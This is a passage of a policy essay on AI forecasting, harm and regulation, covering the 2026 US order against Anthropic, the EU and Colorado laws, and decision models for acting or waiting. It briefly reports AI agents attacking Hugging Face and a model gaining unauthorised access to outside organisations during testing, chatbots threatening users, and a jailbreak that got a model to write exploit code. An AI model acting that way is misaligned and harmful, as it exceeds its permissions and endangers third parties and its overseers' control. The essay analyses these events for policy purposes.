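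Forecasts of ability and of harm have come closest together on cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which surprised even Cotra. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in October AI-assisted audits led to the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

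The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites, and many administrators had hurried to install the fixes. A warning about harm can therefore prevent the harm and then look mistaken. Forecasts of benchmark scores don't have this problem, because few people try to stop models from scoring well. But anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can use the excuse that people listened. This defence is fair only if they can point to precautions that plausibly made the difference.

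Forecasters can also underestimate harm. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team lists this only as a possible miss, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a botnet, not that one would. A botnet on that scale before September 2027 would confirm his warning, but the absence of one would not refute it. The agents may have lacked the ability, or the companies may have kept capable agents contained. Tests on isolated networks could help show which explanation is right, though no simulated network exactly reproduces the internet. The warning would be easier to assess if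 Amodei named in advance a test result that would show he was wrong.

### From ability to effect

Even when AI gains an ability on schedule, the effect in the world may come later or be smaller. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Models with similar benchmark results can also differ a lot at work. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the human standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

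The models failed mostly because of poor judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. METR found much the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check each answer, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research question is worth asking.

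The gap also appears outside research groups. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently only one of the limits on new software, and perhaps customers did not want much more of it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. The prediction came true by its deadline, though OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

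This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ability turns into economic effect slowly, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks. A program can check whether an attack has worked, so hacking is more like the tasks on which AI improves fastest than like choosing a research topic. Attackers also need less reliability than employers do, since one success in ten attempts may be enough if the failures have no consequences.

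### Why a good record on benchmarks does not validate forecasts of catastrophe

The record of capability forecasts favours those who called for urgency. Superforecasters, experts and Cotra all predicted slower progress than occurred on several of the clearest measures, and *AI 2027*, which many people dismissed as fiction, was off by months or a few years on most of the predictions that can be checked so far. Simple trend lines did so well that it is hard to call capability forecasts worthless. A better criticism is that the measures exaggerate how useful AI is in ordinary work, and Naam, Epoch and METR all provide evidence for this.

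The record on harm favours the critics, though less strongly. Warnings about disinformation came years before any comparable effect, and the feared mass-casualty attacks have not happened. But few predictions of harm came with dates, and the most severe harms were not forecast to happen this soon.

A good record of forecasting AI progress does not carry over to forecasting harm, because a catastrophe requires more than ability. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will be able to attack power grids by 2028. One thinks there is a 50% chance that a person or an AI system will then try, and a 50% chance that the defences will fail if they do. The other puts these chances at 10% and 5%. Their estimates of a disaster are 22.5% and 0.45%, a fiftyfold difference. No benchmark result can show which forecaster is right.

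The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This doesn't support the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, either. They also underestimated AI progress, so anyone whose optimism depended on slow progress has reason to revise it.

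A few years without a catastrophe also cannot show whether the yearly risk is high or low. Someone might think it is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After one year without a catastrophe, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. After five such years, it should still be about 38%. If the yearly risk is 10%, there is a 41% chance of a catastrophe during those five years, so waiting for a better record is dangerous.

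Smaller events can provide evidence sooner. Researchers can forecast how often agents will escape their test environments, how quickly attackers will exploit a newly published flaw, or how much a model will help novices in a supervised laboratory task, and then compare the forecasts with the results. These questions are about the steps between ability and disaster, which the two imagined forecasters disagree about. So far, most people who make dated predictions about AI have forecast test scores, revenue and computing power.

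## What happened when governments moved fast

Critics of rapid intervention predict that hurried government action will go wrong. The best test of this so far came in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. The European Union and Colorado provide two slower cases. Each adopted a broad AI law in 2024, then changed it before some or all of its duties applied.

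### The order against Anthropic

Under the voluntary scheme in Trump's order of 2 June, a developer could let the government examine a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order did not change the powers that departments already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

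On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a few partners who defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

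Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Bloomberg, rather than the government, published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick had cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but he did not explain what those services could do with them.

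David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable.

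Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As far as it could tell, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

On 30 June, after studying Amazon's report, Anthropic added that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model it tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5.

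If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But most of the technical details came only from the company, and outsiders could not tell whether officials knew of something worse.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had given the company a chance to fix the problem first. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what standard he had applied and whether other models had the same ability.

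### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate rule lets it require a licence for an item that might reach foreign military intelligence. It can impose this requirement by writing privately to one company, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had often done this for chips, but never for access to an AI model.

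Using a model probably does not count as an export. Someone in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power. The rule on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national.

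Rozenshtein nevertheless thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. Export law covers information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so it might cover answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. That reading would support controlling certain answers more easily than banning all use. Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to lift a restriction imposed by the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

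### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, presumably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after 18 days offline. It had been on sale for three days before the order.

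Lutnick had imposed the controls in private but announced their withdrawal on X, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

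The order did produce one safety measure, a new Anthropic filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which inconveniences users every day. If weaker models could already do what Amazon had made Fable do, the filter gave users little added protection.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

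OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, but it was unclear how officials would choose them. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical tests, with general release due on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

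OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. No law required it to have a licence, but Lutnick had just shown what he could do to a company he considered uncooperative. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

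Choosing the 20 organisations did not show the government what OpenAI's own agents were doing with the model. The first alert about the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face came on 27 June, the day after the preview began.

### Secret power or a missing law

Critics of regulation see the June order as an example of how officials use discretion. Lutnick used a secret letter against one company, Anthropic, without a published standard, while other companies kept selling models that could reportedly do the same things. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. On 19 June, with both models still offline, Trump said he did not consider Anthropic a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios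 He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

Supporters of regulation blame the lack of a law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic also complained that the order had not followed the kind of transparent legal process it wanted for blocking models.

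The supporters' explanation is incomplete because Lutnick did not need a new law to publish his reasons, give Anthropic a week or test competing models against the same standard. A new law also would not necessarily stop a future commerce secretary from sending another letter, unless Congress also limited the export power. The critics' case is incomplete too, because the order is strong evidence against giving officials open-ended power over individual models, but not against a disclosure law like SB 53, which gives them no such power. The order is also poor evidence that regulation protects incumbents, since it hurt one of the leading companies.

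Some legislators want the government to have this power. Ted Lieu, one of the Democrats who had questioned Lutnick, joined a Republican colleague in July to introduce an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu seems to have objected to how Lutnick used the power, not to the government having it.

Speed caused the worst of the damage to customers. With more than 90 minutes, Anthropic might have found a way to verify American users and keep serving them. Speed would have been worth that damage if Fable had really given foreign spies a new weapon. The deeper problem was that nobody had agreed how to judge whether it had, because the industry has no common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards.

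Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Anthropic says the bypass in Amazon's report would score very low on the first point. A published scale would make it harder for officials to single out a company, but the companies drafting this one would benefit if it rarely led to a recall.

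There is little sign that lobbying by a competitor caused the order. Amazon, the reported source of the complaint, is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from a long shutdown.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems were to start applying two years later. These rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these rules would have applied.

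According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the burden on companies was "heavier than expected" because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission had contributed to the delay. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on which systems counted as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

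Missing standards therefore explain the postponement better than haste alone. Developers of hiring software know their systems must be accurate and robust, but until someone publishes a standard, they have to guess how accurate is enough. Legislators set the deadline before they knew how long the standards would take. The European Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards or other guidance were available. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may cause the same problem again if the standards are late.

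Industry also complained about the burden during consultations, which may have helped persuade legislators, but the deadlines had in fact been missed.

The postponement saved companies from paying for work they might have had to redo once the standards appeared. But people whom these systems assess for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. Some will wait longer still, because the duties do not apply to a type of system already on the market when they begin, as long as its design stays the same. A company that starts selling applicant-screening software in November 2027 can still sell the same version to private employers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to meet all of them. The delay itself gives incumbents an advantage, though a limited one, because they will lose the exemption if they improve their products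 significantly.

The amendment was a partial retreat. It added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that people had already observed. It also left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in force. Those developers already had a code of practice that described how to comply, which is probably one reason their rules stayed on schedule.

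### Europe's first investigations

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its first test concerned incidents from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

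On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not have the authority to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned this. The exemption is a bigger obstacle in OpenAI's case, because most of the activity came from a prototype that the company did not plan to release.

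Europe's procedure has been far slower than Lutnick's. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July, and formal proceedings may begin five or six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several more models since the attack. But the companies know which law the Commission is relying on, have had a chance to answer, and have kept their products on sale. The delay would matter much more if agents were causing damage that only a regulator could stop. The law was in place before the incidents, so the Commission could start asking questions without waiting for legislators to agree on a new one.

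### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law of its kind, before it took effect. The act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to apply. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

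Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) recounts that Polis signed the original Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the date to 30 June 2026.

The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website. The legislature passed the replacement within weeks, 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

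Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments of a system's effects. Companies still have to keep records and tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The new law also changes who pays. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the original law as imposing joint and several liability, under which any responsible company may have to pay all the damages. Suppose a hiring system causes $1 million of harm, and a court finds the developer 10% at fault and the employer 90%. Under that rule, the developer could owe the full $1 million if the employer is bankrupt. Under the new law, it would owe only its own share, $100,000, and only if the employer had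 used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This addresses the complaint that a developer should not have to pay for how others use its model.

Vagueness was a large part of the trouble, and critics of the original Act worried that lawyers could exploit its ambiguities. The new wording may not be much clearer. A system is now covered if it "materially influences" a decision, whereas before it had to be a "substantial factor" in one. But the attorney general must now write detailed rules, which was optional under the original Act.

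Lobbying mattered too. Technology companies had warned that the law would drive business out of Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between these companies and groups that wanted more protection for consumers. The lopsided votes suggest that by May few legislators of either party wanted to defend the original law, but the votes do not show whether argument, lobbying or the federal lawsuit had changed their minds.

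Critics cited the Act as a warning against hasty regulation well before its repeal. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argued that national firms would have to redesign their systems for Colorado or withdraw features everywhere. But he wanted the few companies that train the largest models to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 has similar requirements. The trouble in Colorado came from regulating thousands of ordinary uses of AI, so a critic of that law could still accept early rules for frontier developers.

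The two-year delay spared companies the cost of assessments that Colorado no longer requires, but it also left residents without the protections that legislators had promised, the strongest of which are now gone. Because the Act never applied, nobody can know whether the assessments would have uncovered discrimination or whether companies would have left the state.

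## How to choose between acting now and waiting

Colorado's legislators wrote their AI Act before they knew much about how companies would use the systems it covered, and then had to replace it. If they had waited until the effects were clear, employers and banks might have come to depend on those systems too heavily to change them cheaply. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

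### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The evidence dilemma applies the same idea to AI.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but so much else depends on cars that it is hard to change them.

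*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives a similar example from the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in 1976. In 1988 a student released a program to count the connected machines, and it spread out of control, compromising 5% to 10% of them within a day. The courts punished the student, but the weaknesses remained as the internet grew into a commercial network.

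Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. This is a strong objection, because it means Collingridge's approach still needs a rough forecast.

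The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of nuclear power. Experts could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare accident, but a few competent organisations ran the plants, so governments could insist on several layers of protection. In the 1970s scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments while they studied the risks, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though they may have been lucky.

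Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in how controllable it is, as long as a handful of companies keep their models on their own servers. It becomes much harder to control once a developer publishes the weights. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts AI in general among the hardest technologies to manage because the name covers so many different activities. A law limited to frontier models avoids some of that difficulty.

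### Option value

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the classic work on it by Arrow and Fisher and by Dixit and Pindyck. Someone who makes an irreversible commitment can't change it when they learn more, so it has to offer more than a slight expected gain to be worth making.

Passing a law that is hard to repeal gives up the option of changing course later. Dickinson argues that updating rules is so slow and legally risky for American agencies that they often rely on informal guidance instead. Option value therefore favours delay when legislators expect their mistakes to be hard to correct. But a government also gives up an option when it lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can withdraw them, so in that case option value favours acting early.

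An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares acting now with waiting in climate policy. A planner can cut emissions now or wait for research on how strongly the climate reacts to them. Waiting is better if delay does no damage, because the planner can match the cuts to what the research finds, but acting now may be better if delay makes the cuts more expensive.

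The exercise's formulas imply that the planner should compare two numbers. The first is the proportion by which delay would raise the cost of cuts. The second is the amount by which research would reduce the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the average estimate. The planner should act now if the first number is larger. For example, if the average estimate is 3 degrees of warming and research would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1, the second number is 0.9 ÷ 9, or 10%. The planner should then act now if delay would make the cuts more than 10% more expensive.

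For realistic climate models, the exercise reports, irreversibility usually outweighs the value of waiting. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show what the choice depends on for a rule on frontier AI. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that AI poses a serious danger.
- *q* is the chance that, if it does, a clear warning comes in time.
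- *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent.
- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *C* is the cost of the rule.

The government can adopt the rule now, or wait and adopt it only after a warning. If the danger arrives without a warning, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), acting now prevents harm of *eH*. If no warning ever comes, which has probability 1 − *pq*, waiting saves *C*. Acting now is therefore better when

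*p*(1 − *q*)*eH* > (1 − *pq*)*C*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *e* is 30%, *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. These numbers are invented.

| Chance of a warning in time | Expected harm prevented by acting now | Expected cost saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.875 | Act now |
| 80% | 3 | 4.8 | Wait |

Acting now and waiting come out equal when the chance of a timely warning is about 68%. Two people who agree about the danger, the rule and its cost can therefore still disagree about when to act if one of them thinks a timely warning is more likely.

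A warning is useful only if the government responds to it. If there is an 80% chance of a warning and a 60% chance that legislators then act in time, *q* is only 48%, and acting now is the better choice under the model. The response to the Hugging Face attack is discouraging, since Congress had still passed no binding law on frontier models about five months later.

Governments can also run a small trial before they decide. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies deciding whether to adopt AI while it improves quickly. They can commit, wait, or pay for a small trial first. The trial is worthwhile only if it changes what the company can do later.

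The same reasoning applies to a disclosure rule. With the numbers above and a 50% chance of warning, the expected cost is 42.6 for waiting and 40 for acting now, counting both the rule and the harm it fails to prevent. If a disclosure rule costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely warning to 80%, adopting it and then waiting has a lower expected cost, 39.2. But if officials ignore what they learn, the expected cost of this plan rises to 43.6, more than acting now or waiting without the disclosure rule.

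Britain has tried a version of this, learning a good deal about AI without binding developers. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, ministers set up the institute that later ran the hacking tests on open-weight models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

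### What belongs in the cost of a rule

Audits and paperwork are only part of *C*. If a rule entrenches the leading companies, customers may pay higher prices and miss out on products that start-ups would have built, every year until the rule is repealed. If it discourages open-weight releases, hospitals and researchers lose models they could have run privately. These losses overlap, since fewer open models also means less competition, so an estimate should not count the higher prices twice.

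*C* should also include delayed benefits and a smaller lead over China, which could change the answer. With a 50% chance of warning, acting now stops being worthwhile once *C* rises above about 7.7. A licence with a direct cost of 5 would be worthwhile on that cost alone, but not if the delays and the smaller lead added another 3.

The evidence that regulation delays benefits comes mostly from other technologies. The economists Galasso and Luo found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended. Legal uncertainty can apparently discourage inventors before any court awards damages.

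Fear of a technology can also keep people dependent on something worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares nuclear power with coal. Researchers expect the Chernobyl disaster to kill about 4,000 people through cancer. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans through respiratory illness in 2010 alone. This is a good argument against banning a useful technology over one frightening accident, but not against safety rules, because strict rules are a large part of why nuclear power has killed so few people.

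The loss from briefly delaying a frontier model is much smaller than the total value of AI, because people can keep using the previous model. If a new model would produce $10 billion a year more in benefits than the old one, a three-month delay would lose about $2.5 billion. The loss would be smaller if companies take a long time to put new models to use, as the slow growth in software releases suggests, and much larger if the new model would soon lead to a treatment for a common disease.

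Economic theory can favor slower adoption of a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage would be proportional to the productivity gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more productive technology would do more harm if it went wrong, which makes it more valuable to learn about the risks first. The abstract of the paper's later version adds that the damage must also be large.

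The choice between acting now and waiting depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, slowing adoption also slows learning, which makes it much less appealing. This reasoning works well for small, reversible harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but poorly for a danger that might do irreparable damage the first time it occurs.

### The lead over China

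The argument about China assumes that American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. However, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that China already required developers to register models and label AI-generated content, while the United States had neither requirement in force. These requirements may slow frontier research very little, so the finding does not show that Chinese companies would face a burden comparable to an American licence.

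The best recent measurements of the American lead over China are in hacking, where the best Chinese open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models in July 2026. Suppose a rule slowed American developers by 10% and did not affect their Chinese rivals. The Americans would lose 1.2 months of their lead each year, so a four-month lead would last a little over three years. A rule that delayed their research by six months would eliminate that lead in a single delay.

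A six-month wait for permission to release a model would do less damage, because the developer could keep working on the next one. The American government could also use the unreleased model for defence. A disclosure rule that takes a few employees' time should have almost no effect on the lead.

Some rules might even help the United States compete. If adversaries can steal American models, as Paul Christiano fears, a security standard would protect its lead. The California report also argues that strict quality and safety standards have made American technology more competitive abroad, and that a serious failure could damage the reputation of American AI. This is plausible, but the report does not measure the effect.

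Competition with China is therefore a strong reason to avoid long, one-sided restrictions on development, but a weak reason to oppose rules that cause little delay. It may affect *e* as well as *C*. If a restriction moved frontier development to a less careful company or country, it would prevent less harm, so *e* would fall and, in the worst case, become negative.

### What the model leaves out

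The model treats the choice as a single decision, whereas a legislature can reconsider every year. It also assumes that a rule adopted after a warning works as well as one adopted earlier, which is false if agencies need two years to hire staff and write standards.

It also leaves out false alarms. A government that waits may still adopt a rule after an incident that looked worse than it was, as may have happened with the June order against Anthropic. Including false alarms would reduce the savings from waiting.

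Costs and benefits also fall on different people. A start-up's investors may pay for a rule that protects strangers, and a leading company may profit from the same rule. Adding these amounts together hides the political question of who should bear which risk.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows *p*, *q*, *e* or *H*, and a large enough *H* can justify almost anything. If *p* is reduced to one in 10,000 and *H* is raised to a million, with a 50% chance of warning, the expected harm that acting now prevents doubles from 7.5 to 15, even though the danger is 500 times less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this use of numbers that nobody can check. The model can help people find out where they disagree, but it can't justify a law by itself.

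### How much evidence a rule needs

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" measures only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 similarly argued that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

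Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened than unprecedented ones. But a good record doesn't rule out a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger showed when it exploded after nine successful flights.

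They also point out that the statement did not disclose that five of the 17 researchers had ties to technology companies. A note added later said that some of them had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies. Readers should know about such interests, but they don't determine whether the argument for evidence is sound.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, and process rules, which limit how a developer does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the evidence.

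They propose 15 such measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They answer the complaint about cost by saying that the leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome ones. That is a good answer for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not for a challenger that has made no such promise and has less money.

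Critics also complain that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That reply will not reassure critics who expect legislators to panic or to listen mainly to large companies.

The California report moved the two sides closer together. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 statement and opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The report endorsed no particular bill, but it accepted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. It also recommended disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting to better inform later decisions.

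The report notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. This example supports using predictions in general more than it supports any particular prediction about AI, because there is no theory of AI as reliable as nuclear physics.

Both sides also choose historical examples that suit their case. Casper and his co-authors and the California report both discuss tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but American regulation began only in 1966, with a one-line warning on the packet. Meanwhile, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that kept the public in doubt. Dickinson chooses cases in which people overreacted, such as early fears about printing, magazines and elevators. To find out how often early alarm is justified, someone would have to study a full list of warnings, including forgotten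 ones.

Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of some leading AI companies publicly warn that their products could be catastrophic. But they still withhold much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge those warnings.

### Measures meant to suit both sides

Several proposals are meant to provide some of the protection of early action without its usual drawbacks. The table compares them on the three main objections to fast regulation.

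| Measure | Does it favour large companies? | Does it burden open-weight developers? | Does it depend on forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little, if it exempts small firms | Little | Little |
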